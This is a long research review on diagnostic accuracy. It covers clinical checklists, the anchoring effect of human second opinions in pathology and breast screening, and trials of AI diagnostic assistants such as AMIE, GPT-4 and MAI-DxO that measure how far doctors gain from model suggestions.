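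The most recent trial was also disappointing. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) asked 31 paediatricians in the Balearic Islands to each read ten ECGs from children. Some were given a checklist of ten warning signs, most of them listed with the heart conditions they might indicate. Paediatricians with the checklist detected 72.5% of the ECGs that signalled a risk of sudden death, compared with 79.2% for those without it, but the difference was not significant. Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest a checklist may not be enough when doctors lack specialist knowledge.

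A content checklist may help most when it prompts the doctor to go back to the patient for more facts. In one trial that AHRQ summarises, a checklist for examining the heart raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%. It helped only the residents who could get more information while using it.

### Naming possible diagnoses

A list of diagnoses can suggest one a doctor hadn't considered, while a list of features helps her decide where to look. Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013), in *Effects of the use of differential diagnosis checklist and general de-biasing checklist*, compared lists of diagnoses with a process checklist. They asked 188 medical students for the three most likely diagnoses in each of five cases. The students answered immediately, then again after reading each checklist. Half of them read the list of diagnoses first.

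Al-Khafaji and colleagues report 67% accuracy with the list of diagnoses and 60% without it. The process checklist did not significantly improve accuracy. According to the review for AHRQ, the list of diagnoses helped in difficult cases, but checklists made students less accurate in easy ones. This makes sense because a list can only distract a student who already has the right answer.

But the evidence for this pattern is weak. Sibbald and colleagues (2019) describe the differences in Shimizu's study as very small and inconsistent, with one group of students doing better only on the easy cases and the other only on the difficult ones. The students also answered every case three times, so some of the change may have come from rereading the cases.

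Two other trials tested checklists of named conditions and had opposite results. Kok and colleagues (2017) gave medical students a checklist of commonly missed findings on chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung. On X-rays with several abnormalities, students found 50.1% of the abnormalities with the checklist and 41.9% without it.

Ely and Graber (2015), in *Checklists to prevent diagnostic errors*, ran a pilot trial of lists of diagnoses with real patients. Each doctor in the checklist group first gave a diagnosis, then read the list for the patient's symptom aloud in front of the patient and could revise the diagnosis. The lists did not significantly reduce errors. A larger trial could still find a benefit, but this result suggests that gains on written cases may not carry over to the clinic.

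### The evidence taken together

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 experiments, with 2,732 participants, on tools that doctors could use while seeing patients. The results varied widely, partly because three of the studies had trained people with the tool beforehand. Without those three, the average effect was 0.20 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with such a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one. Staal and colleagues call this effect small but clinically important. They could not identify anything that made the benefit larger, so their analysis doesn't settle whether tools that supply content work better than reminders.

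Al-Khafaji and colleagues found 14 studies that measured whether checklists reduced diagnostic error. Seven reported an improvement, six did not and one had mixed results. Four of the five studies that compared the same people before and after using a checklist reported an improvement, but only two of the six randomised trials did. The randomised trials deserve more weight, because improvement in a before-and-after study may come from looking at the case a second time rather than from the checklist.

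Both of the successful randomised trials used checklists with specific content. One was Kok's X-ray trial. In the other, people reading ECGs corrected 27% of their errors with a checklist and 4% without it. Two trials are not many, but together with the poor results of SLOW and other general reminders, they suggest that giving doctors specific information works better than telling them to think again.

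### A list with and without the right answer

The most important problem with AI suggestions is that the list may not include the patient's disease, and most trials of content checklists leave this problem out. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) designed their experiment around it in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. No earlier checklist trial more closely resembles giving a doctor an AI model's list.

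Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath, caused by conditions such as pneumonia. For each patient, the student watched a 30-second video, chose from 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray or a recording of heart sounds, and gave a final diagnosis with a confidence rating from 10 to 100.

Kämmer and colleagues randomly assigned the students to three groups. The control group gave only a final diagnosis. The prompt group also wrote down every diagnosis they considered and ranked them before deciding. The list group did the same with a sheet of 17 possible diagnoses in alphabetical order. One version of the sheet included the correct diagnosis for three of the six patients, and a second version included it for the other three, so each patient's disease was on the list for some students and missing for others. The students knew that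 the list might not include the correct diagnosis.

| | Control | Prompt only | List without the answer | List with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Diagnoses the student wrote down | – | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Correct diagnosis among them | – | 69% | 66% | 89% |
| Confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 68 | 73 |
| Minutes per case | 2:59 | 3:28 | 4:20 | 3:52 |

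When the list included the correct diagnosis, it raised accuracy from 49% to 75%, and the benefit was not limited to the difficult cases. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, accuracy was 43%, but the drop from 49% was not statistically significant. The prompt alone made no significant difference, in line with the trials of other reminders.

With 17 diagnoses listed in front of them, the students still wrote down only three or four, about as many as doctors usually consider. A complete list improved which diagnoses they considered rather than how many. Even when the correct diagnosis was on the sheet, they got a quarter of the cases wrong.

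The most worrying result is that students became more confident with either list, even when it omitted the correct diagnosis. They therefore could not use their confidence to tell that the diagnosis was missing. Kämmer and colleagues estimate that these students were about 10 points more confident than the control group, after adjusting for case difficulty and whether the answer was right.

The list did not lead students to order more tests, or more relevant ones. This is weak evidence about real practice, because the only drawback to ordering a test in the simulation was the time it took, and students in every group ordered at least 22 of the 30 on average.

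### How often must the list be right?

The accuracy figures give a rough answer. Let p be the share of cases in which the list includes the correct diagnosis. Students with the list get 75% of those cases right and 43% of the rest. They match the control group when

**0.75p + 0.43(1 − p) = 0.49**

which gives p = 0.06 / 0.32, or about 19%. A list that includes the right answer in one case out of five would therefore do no harm on average, and a better list would help. If it included the answer in 80% of cases, accuracy would be about 69%.

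The prompt group is arguably a fairer comparison because those students also wrote down and ranked their ideas. They got 53% right, and using that figure for comparison raises the break-even point to about 31%.

Both figures are uncertain because the harm from an incomplete list is uncertain. Kämmer and colleagues estimated that such a list caused a loss of 3 percentage points compared with the control group, after adjusting for case difficulty, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15 to a gain of 9. They estimated the benefit of a complete list at 23 points. A loss of 3 points would lower the break-even point to about 12%, and a loss of 15 would raise it to about 40%. If an incomplete list does no harm, there is no break-even point, and any list is worth having.

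Average results can also hide harm to some patients. Kämmer and colleagues chose which diagnoses to leave off, so each disease was missing from the list for some students and present for others. A list in ordinary use is more likely to omit rare diseases. It could easily exceed the break-even point and still fail patients with those diseases, whose doctors most need help.

### What an incomplete list changed

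In the second calculation, the probability of a correct diagnosis is coverage multiplied by selection. The experiment measured coverage directly, as the share of cases in which students wrote down the correct diagnosis. Dividing accuracy by coverage gives the implied selection.

| | Coverage | Implied selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| List without the answer | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
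| List with the answer | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Students with the incomplete list wrote down the missing diagnosis in 66% of cases, nearly as often as students who had no list. But once they had thought of it, they chose it only about 65% of the time, compared with about 77% for students with no list. This difference in choosing explains about 8 points of the 10-point gap in accuracy between the two groups, and thinking of the diagnosis slightly less often explains about 2.

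Students may have taken the sheet as advice about which diagnoses were plausible. The 17 listed diagnoses would then look stronger than any others the students thought of themselves. This would also explain why selection was highest when the list included the right answer. Warning the students that the list might be incomplete evidently didn't remove the effect, if there was one.

This evidence is only suggestive, because Kämmer and colleagues did not test selection and the calculation assumes that students chose their final diagnosis from the ones they had written down. Students with the incomplete list wrote down the correct diagnosis in fewer than 60 cases, so chance could explain the fall. The participants were fourth-year students, who may trust a printed list more than an experienced doctor would, and all six patients had textbook versions of their diseases.

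If the effect is real, asking doctors to write down their own ideas would not be enough to protect them from an incomplete list. The students in this experiment wrote down their ideas, and most of the apparent harm came afterwards, when they chose among them.

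## Second opinions and the effect of knowing the first one

A checklist names many diagnoses that a patient might have, whereas a colleague who gives a second opinion usually names one, after looking at the same patient or biopsy. The doctor therefore has more reason to believe the colleague's diagnosis, and more reason to stop looking for others. Researchers have studied this by comparing doctors who know the first opinion with doctors who don't.

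### How often a second opinion changes the diagnosis

A second opinion is meant to catch a wrong diagnosis or a poor treatment plan before it harms the patient. Many patients also want reassurance. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of second opinions requested by patients. In a Japanese survey and an American second-opinion programme, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%.

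The rate can be higher when a doctor or nurse refers the patient. According to Mayo Clinic's *Why second opinions are good for patients*, 21% of 286 patients referred there received a completely different diagnosis, 66% received a more precise version of the original, and 12% had the original confirmed.

These figures don't measure how often ordinary diagnoses are wrong, because people rarely seek a second opinion about minor illnesses that clear up, such as a sore throat. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) shows how much this selection matters. It followed 173 patients who came to a Dutch university hospital for a second opinion, 147 of whom had no diagnosis when they arrived. The hospital made a new diagnosis in 23 patients, but only two of these replaced an earlier diagnosis.

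When a second opinion changes a diagnosis, the second doctor may be the one who is wrong. Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023) tried to separate good changes from bad ones in *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*. Specialists reviewed the records of 120 people who had sought a second opinion at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The reviewers expected the second opinion to help 42 patients, mostly by sparing them some treatment, and to harm two. But the reviewers worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering themselves, and they predicted patients' outcomes rather than checking them.

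### Pathologists who saw a colleague's diagnosis

*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of how knowing the first diagnosis affects the second doctor's. Dermatopathologists diagnose skin diseases by examining tissue under a microscope. The 149 who took part each read 18 biopsies of moles and melanomas, which experts often disagree about. These biopsies fall into five classes, from harmless to invasive cancer.

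At least a year later, the researchers sent each pathologist the same slides again without saying they were repeats. For some slides, chosen at random, they added a real diagnosis by another dermatopathologist. This diagnosis was always either more severe or less severe than the participant's first diagnosis. For the rest, they said that no earlier diagnosis was available.

Pathologists often change their minds when they reread a slide, so the researchers compared rereadings of slides that came with a diagnosis to rereadings of slides that came without one. The table shows how many times as likely the pathologists were to move toward a diagnosis when they saw it. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* gives the figures for correct and incorrect first readings, judged against the consensus of three experts.

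| Participant's own first reading | Shown a more severe diagnosis | Shown a less severe diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| All readings | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Correct | 1.96 | 1.37 |
| Incorrect | 1.46 | 1.32 |

If 20% of readings would have become more severe anyway, a ratio of 1.52 would raise that to about 30%. The Medical Republic's *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?* reports that nearly a third of the pathologists had said beforehand that first diagnoses did not influence them at all, but that the results for this group were similar. Asking doctors whether a suggestion affected them is therefore a poor way to find out.

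A colleague's diagnosis is evidence, as is a model's suggestion, so moving towards it is not necessarily a mistake. Ideally, the diagnosis would sway a pathologist more when her own reading was wrong than when it was right. There was no sign of this in the trial. The ratio for more severe diagnoses was higher after correct readings than after wrong ones, although the difference could be due to chance.

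The trial shows that a colleague's wrong diagnosis can lead an expert away from the right one. Elmore's statement to The Medical Republic that knowing the first diagnosis lowers accuracy is broader than this finding. The added diagnosis in the trial always differed from the participant's own, so it had to be wrong whenever the participant had been right. In ordinary practice, the first diagnosis often agrees with what the second doctor would have said, and when it doesn't, it may be the better of the two. The trial doesn't show how often experts are misled in practice or whether helpful influence makes up for it.

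Another study by the same research group came closer to answering that. *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of getting three opinions on 100 biopsies. In one, three dermatopathologists worked independently. In the other, the second saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both earlier ones. The final diagnosis was the class that at least two of them chose, or the middle one if all three differed.

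| | One reader | Three independent readers | Three readers who saw earlier diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three chose the same class | – | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three chose the same class, when the final diagnosis was wrong | – | 19.0% | 29.9% |

Extra opinions improved accuracy by about four percentage points, whether or not the readers knew the earlier diagnoses. This is good evidence that sharing a first opinion doesn't make the final diagnosis worse on average. These were ordinary first opinions that were right more often than not, so following them presumably corrected some errors and spread others.

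Sharing earlier diagnoses did make wrong ones harder to spot. When three readers worked independently and the final diagnosis was wrong, at least one had disagreed in 81% of cases, which could have prompted another look. When readers saw the earlier diagnoses, that figure fell to 70%. Third readers were also more confident when they agreed with both earlier opinions, even if all three were wrong. Easy slides produce both agreement and confidence, so seeing the earlier diagnoses may not explain all of that confidence. But a patient who hears that three experts agree will probably assume they reached their conclusions separately.

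### Whose opinion sways whom

Doctors don't follow every first opinion. Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012), in *Do First Opinions Affect Second Opinions?*, gave 172 orthopaedic surgeons and 160 neurologists in Israel eight imaginary cases and asked them to choose a treatment. Some doctors in each specialty also learned what another physician had recommended.

Surgeons who knew that the other physician had suggested an intervention had about 1.4 times the odds of choosing a more interventionist treatment, compared with surgeons who did not know. The effect was significant in four of the eight cases. Among neurologists, the odds were about 1.1 times as high, and the effect was not significant. The surgeons may have been easier to sway, but the uncertainty ranges for the two results overlap, so the difference between the specialties could be due to chance. The survey also covered treatments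 rather than diagnoses, and a more interventionist treatment was not necessarily worse.

Experience made no difference in either specialty, but the difference in experience between the two doctors may matter more. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 sets of mammograms (breast X-rays) from north-east Scotland. Two people read each set, and the second could look at the first one's decision. Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more years of experience than they did, and less with those who had fewer. The records don't show which second readers looked, but one who didn't look would have no obvious way of agreeing more with more experienced colleagues.

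Some of this is courtesy. Elmore told The Medical Republic that clinicians said they wanted to support the first doctor and not upset them. Doctors don't have that reason to agree with an AI model, so evidence from human second opinions may overstate how far they would follow one. But a doctor may also defer to a model because she thinks it knows more than she does, as junior readers seem to do with senior ones.

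### Why two readers are better than one

An *independent judgment* is one a person forms without knowing another person's answer. Its value is easiest to see in breast screening, where the second reader's main job is to find cancers that the first missed.

Suppose 100 women with breast cancer come for screening, and each reader misses 20% of cancers. The clinic calls a woman back for more tests if either reader suspects cancer. The first reader misses the cancer in 20 of the women. An independent second reader finds 16 of those and misses 4, so the two together miss 4%.

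Now suppose the second reader copies the first one's decision half the time. Of the 20 women the first reader missed, she copies the decision for 10 and misses them all. She reads the other 10 mammograms herself and misses 2. Together the two readers now miss 12 women, three times as many as before. In general, if each reader misses a share m of cancers and the second copies a share c of decisions, then

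**P(both miss) = m × [c + (1 − c) × m]**

If the second reader copies everything from the first, both miss the same 20% and her reading adds nothing, even though her eyesight and training are the same in all three versions.

Real readers are never this independent, even if they never speak to each other, because some tumours are hard for anyone to see. Suppose that 10 of the 100 cancers are practically invisible and that each reader also misses 10 of the other 90. Each reader still misses 20% overall. But if their misses among those 90 are independent, both readers now miss the 10 invisible cancers and about one more, or 11% in total. Keeping the first decision secret prevents copying, but it doesn't help with cancers that both readers would miss on their own.

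Second readers can catch cancers that first readers miss. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two readers independently examined each of 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The first readers' decisions led to the discovery of 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women. 82 of them had cancer, and the other 530 recalls were false alarms.

The largest study of copying is *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), in which Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed the records of 1,119,191 women in England. Some screening centres hid the first reader's decision from the second and others did not. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if that decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden.

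When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, however, second readers recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not they knew the first reader's decision. They seem to have copied only decisions to recall. Such copying causes false alarms rather than missed cancers. It could do so in England because a third reader or a group settled disagreements, but recalls that both readers agreed on could often go ahead without that check.

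The outcomes fit this explanation. Centres that hid the first decision recalled slightly fewer women than other centres (3.96% against 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. But their first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women than first readers elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues therefore can't rule out that these centres differed in other ways, such as having more experienced staff.

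A Dutch study they summarise, by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), had a result closer to the invented calculation. The screening programme in that study recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed. It detected 83.1% of cancers when the second reader did not know the first decision and 75.5% when she did. Independent reading also caused more false alarms (2.6% of women screened, compared with 2.2%). The harm from copying therefore seems to depend on which decisions people copy and what the clinic does when they disagree.

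### Reading first and comparing afterwards

There is a good case for telling the second doctor what the first one thought. The first doctor may have noticed something that the second would miss, such as a small cluster of abnormal cells at the edge of a slide, and knowing where to look can save the second doctor time. De Vries and colleagues suggest letting newly qualified readers see the first opinion so that they can learn from it. They found no link between how often pairs of readers agreed and how many cancers the pairs detected.

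Agreement between the first two readers also reduces the work for a third. In the Scottish data, a pair with an agreement score of 0.8 (where 1 is perfect) sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to a third reader than a pair with a score of 0.4. This is a real saving if the readers agree because they are both right, but if one is copying the other, the clinic saves time by losing the check that the second reading was meant to provide.

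Kerr and colleagues propose a compromise in which the second doctor makes a diagnosis without knowing the first, and the two doctors discuss the case if they disagree. The patient gets two independent judgments, and neither doctor has to ignore what the other knows. Nima Mesbah Ardakani, a pathologist in Perth, told The Medical Republic that he and his colleagues already look at the first opinion only after forming their own. A doctor could also form an opinion before looking at an AI model's answer.

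Most of the dermatopathologists whom Kerr and colleagues surveyed look at the slides, then read the first opinion, and only then settle on a diagnosis. The first opinion can't influence their initial look at the slides, but it can influence their diagnosis, and there is no record of what they would have said alone. If the second doctor writes down her diagnosis before reading the first opinion, she can still change her mind, but others can see that she did and ask why.

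The compromise takes more time than checking a colleague's answer, and neither of the two pathology studies tested it. It also depends on doctors being willing to disagree openly, since a patient gains little from an independent judgment that the doctor doesn't share. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reports, from interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, that doctors giving second opinions avoided mentioning minor disagreements to protect their relationships with the referring doctors.

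## Whether language models add the right diagnosis to a clinician's list

Doctors could ask software for diagnoses long before language models existed. Early programs such as Quick Medical Reference were tools for baffling cases. The doctor had to describe the patient in the program's own vocabulary, which often took more than 15 minutes, and got back 20 or 30 possibilities. Few doctors used these programs regularly. With Isabel, a later British website for pediatricians, a doctor typed in the main findings in ordinary words and received ten diagnoses within two seconds.

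Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, tested Isabel with 76 paediatricians and medical students. Each participant worked through up to 12 short written cases. They wrote down the diagnoses they would pursue, then saw Isabel's list and could revise their own. They could not reread the case at that point, so rereading does not explain their changes.

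In 12.5% of the 751 attempts, participants who consulted Isabel added at least one diagnosis that two senior paediatricians had judged too important to leave out. The share of lists that included the most likely diagnosis rose from 67.5% to 74.7%. The average list grew from 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7, and the number of irrelevant diagnoses doubled from 0.7 to 1.4. The experiment did not test whether Isabel helped participants choose the right diagnosis from their lists, because nobody had to choose a final one.

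Isabel's users benefited less from its suggestions than they could have. In an earlier test, where one of the developers typed in the findings, Isabel listed the final diagnosis in 95% of cases. That test used different cases, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But Ramnarayan and colleagues describe one participant who had overlooked meningitis, saw it among Isabel's suggestions and still did not add it to their list. Language models produce better lists than Isabel did, but doctors still do not use many of the suggestions.

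### What a model adds to the list

The most detailed measurements come from *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), which tested AMIE, a model Google built for diagnostic reasoning. Twenty American internal medicine specialists read 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two doctors to a case. Both doctors first listed three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their own list with search engines and medical reference works, while the other could use AMIE as well.

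| | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis ranked first | Implied selection | Average length of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors unaided | 33.6% | 15.9% | 0.47 | 6.4 |
| Doctors with search | 44.5% | 24.3% | 0.55 | 6.9 |
| Doctors with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% | 0.49 | 7.6 |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% | 0.49 | 10 |

The second column measures coverage. The third comes closest to measuring the final answer, and dividing it by the second gives the implied selection.

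AMIE clearly helped doctors list the right diagnosis. They added it in 73 cases after using AMIE and dropped it in 11. With search, they added it in 37 cases and dropped it in 12. The net gain was about 20 percentage points with AMIE and about 8 with search. The counts also imply that the AMIE group happened to start lower, with the right diagnosis on 31% of initial lists against 36% for the search group, so the table slightly understates AMIE's advantage.

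The lists also became more complete. Specialists who knew the full case, but not who or what had produced each list, judged how many of the reasonable diagnoses it included. Significantly more lists included all of them when doctors used AMIE than when they used search or worked alone. The specialists also rated the AMIE-assisted lists as more appropriate (4.06 out of 5, against 3.80 with search), so the doctors had not just made the lists longer.

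Doctors with AMIE listed the right diagnosis in 7 percentage points more cases than doctors with search, but ranked it first in only 1 percentage point more. Most of the extra right answers were lower on the list, where they could help a patient only if the doctor tests for several conditions rather than acting on the first choice on the list.

The journal published these cases because they were hard to diagnose, and each includes enough clues for a specialist to solve it. One doctor in the study thought that AMIE was most useful for simpler cases and that it tended to draw conclusions from isolated symptoms in complex ones. The benefit also varied between specialties. With AMIE, doctors listed the right diagnosis in 51% of the neurology cases, compared with 37% with search. In paediatrics, they did no better with AMIE (30%) than with search (33%), though there were only 33 such cases.

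### From a better list to a better answer

Two trials from 2026 suggest that better coverage can lead to better final answers. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France, gave up to three diagnoses for each of several complex kidney cases. The control group had no AI. Doctors in the other group answered first, then saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had produced in advance and could change their answer.

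The second trial came closer to a real consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In about half of these, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions the doctor might ask. The doctor then submitted up to three diagnoses.

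| | Right diagnosis among the three | Right diagnosis first | Implied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cases, no AI | 37.2% | 33.0% | 0.89 |
| Kidney cases, with GPT-5 | 57.5% | 51.5% | 0.90 |
| Simulated consultations, no AI | 62.3% | 47.8% | 0.77 |
| Simulated consultations, with assistant | 74.6% | 57.0% | 0.76 |

In both trials the model improved coverage and left selection almost unchanged, so accuracy rose roughly in proportion to coverage. This is a good result, because selection could easily have fallen once the lists included diagnoses the doctors had not thought of. The evidence from the consultations is weaker, because the 9-point rise in correct first diagnoses could be due to chance. At least one of the researchers is also affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

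A smaller study of 35 hospital case records (Lam and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) had similar results. Resident physicians wrote their own lists, then saw the ranked list from OpenAI's o1, the best of five models on these cases. Their accuracy rose and their lists grew slightly, while the right diagnosis typically stayed at about the same position. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its lists without seeing the AI's, so some of the improvement may have come from rethinking the case.

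Both trials from 2026 compared AI with no help at all, so doctors in the control groups could not look things up as they normally would. In the study of AMIE, search alone raised coverage by about 8 percentage points, so a search engine might provide part of the benefit seen in these trials.

In the nephrology trial, doctors in the AI group got only 25.4% of cases right before they saw the suggestion, compared with 37.2% in the control group. Chance may explain some of this gap, or doctors who expected help may have put less effort into their first answer. Either way, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% within the AI group exaggerates the benefit. The 20-point difference between that 57.5% and the control group's 37.2% is the fairer estimate.

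If missing knowledge is a major cause of errors, the doctors who know least about kidney disease should have benefited most. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between specialists and other doctors, or between more and less experienced doctors, but their trial was too small to rule out such differences.

### The trials of GPT-4

Much of the doubt about AI assistance goes back to an earlier trial with an older model. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4.

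For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the whole form. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). This rules out a large benefit on this score but not a modest one. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 without a physician, using a carefully developed prompt, its median score was 92%.

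The headline score combines coverage and selection with points for correct findings and sensible next steps. Physicians also earned points for any plausible diagnosis, so the score does not measure how often the true condition was on the list. Goh and colleagues analysed the final diagnosis separately. Physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer and 1.9 times the odds of one that was at least partly correct. Neither result was statistically significant, and both are compatible with a worthwhile benefit or none.

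The scoring may also have widened the gap between GPT-4 and the physicians. A language model can fill in every box of a form at length, but a physician with an hour for six cases will probably leave out findings she considers obvious. Some of GPT-4's 16-point advantage over the control group may therefore come from thoroughness rather than better diagnoses.

A second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested physicians on diagnosis and on care decisions, such as whether to biopsy a lump in the lung immediately or wait. Ninety-two physicians worked through five cases that revealed information in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those with only conventional resources scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points. On the diagnosis questions, the scores were 56.8% and 45.8%. Again, these are marks on a scoring guide rather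 than rates of correct final diagnoses, so they don't show whether GPT-4 helped physicians list the right diagnosis or choose it from their list.

Graders gave credit for good answers and took nothing off for bad ones, which favours longer answers. When the researchers adjusted for length, the GPT-4 group's advantage shrank from 6.5 to 3.7 points. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The groups differed little in a separate rating of possible harm, with severe harm possible in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

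GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it. The striking gap between the two in the first trial was absent here, although the confidence interval allows for a difference of 7 to 9 points either way. One possible reason is that physicians find management advice easier to take, because they can add a suggested blood test to a plan without giving anything up, whereas accepting a new final diagnosis means abandoning their own.

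Later results suggest that the first trial's finding may not generalize. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which redesigned ways of working with a model raised scores on the same vignettes from 75% to between 82% and 85%, and a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which physicians who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without it.

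Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases or simulated patients, in which somebody has already collected the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones. A 2026 review by Chen and colleagues covered 4,609 studies of language models in medicine and found only 19 randomised trials among those that used real-world data. Models outperformed people less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Little is known about how often a model adds the right diagnosis to a doctor's list in an ordinary clinic.

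### A system that beats physicians is a different test

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, challenge one another and decide which tests are worth the money. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, describes the benchmark, which turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. In each one, a physician or an AI system asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis.

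According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right in 80% and the physicians in 47%. These final accuracy rates combine coverage, selection and skill in asking for the right information, and do not show which of these made the difference. Although both sets of cases come from the same journal, the 83% is not comparable with the 29% of cases in which AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first, because AMIE could not ask for more facts.

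The comparison also favours the machine because the physicians in the study were generalists working alone. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports an objection by the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals would normally pass such difficult cases to specialists or a team. This objection applies less to the emergency cases, where MAI-DxO also had a large lead.

More importantly for a doctor who wants advice, the study compares AI with physicians and does not test physicians using AI. Suppose MAI-DxO is right in 83 of 100 cases and a doctor alone is right in 36, all of them among the 83. If she kept her correct answers and accepted all 47 that she lacked, she would also reach 83. If she accepted only half of the 47, she would reach about 60. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish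 patient outcomes. Microsoft has started a study in emergency and hospital care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### Why doctors get less than the model has to offer

In the nephrology trial, GPT-5 alone had the right diagnosis among its three diagnoses in 77.1% of cases, while doctors who saw its suggestions reached 57.5%. In the study of AMIE, the figures were 59% and 52%. To explain the gap, researchers have proposed that doctors ask the model too narrow a question, don't ask it at all, or dismiss its answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that the first GPT-4 trial tested none of these explanations. Other evidence makes it possible to check each of them.

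Narrow questions were common. For *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 physicians who had solved cases with GPT-4, and then they analysed the chat logs from both GPT-4 trials. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, some pasted parts of it or wrote a summary, and others typed short queries as if into a search engine. One said they typed in an idea they already had to see whether the data supported it, and did not want a computer to give a diagnosis first. Another noticed that the chatbot picked up details that the physician's own summary had missed.

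Siden and colleagues expected physicians who pasted in the whole case to score higher, because GPT-4 had received the whole case when it scored 92% alone. Those physicians did not score higher on either the diagnostic or the management cases. Physicians chose how much to paste, so those who pasted everything may have been the ones who were struggling, which could hide a benefit of giving the model the full case. The logs also did not allow a reliable comparison of how physicians worded their requests. Still, the amount of information physicians gave the model does not seem to explain much of the gap.

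The other trials also support the conclusion that better questions alone would not have closed the gap between doctors and the model. In the AMIE trial, doctors had the case text already on screen and a suggested opening question that asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. In the nephrology trial, they received GPT-5's suggestion without typing anything. Doctors in both trials still did worse than the model.

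Physicians' failure to consult the model explains even less of the result in the first GPT-4 trial. All 22 physicians whose chat logs survived used the model at least once. On each of four of the six cases, one or two of them didn't use it, which adds up to between four and eight of about 95 attempts. Even if not using it had lowered the score on each of those attempts by the full 16 points by which GPT-4 beat the control group, the average score would have fallen by little more than one point.

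Doctors' failure to consult a model could matter far more outside experiments, because physicians in a trial know that someone wants them to try the tool. Of the 76 people who tested Isabel, only six had been using it every week, although the researchers had recruited the paediatricians from its registered users. In the nephrology trial, 38 of the 97 doctors said they never used language models. Ramnarayan and colleagues cite evidence that doctors often underestimate their need for help, and that the cases they find difficult are not reliably the ones they get wrong. Doctors who consult a model only when they feel unsure will therefore miss some chances to use it to correct their mistakes.

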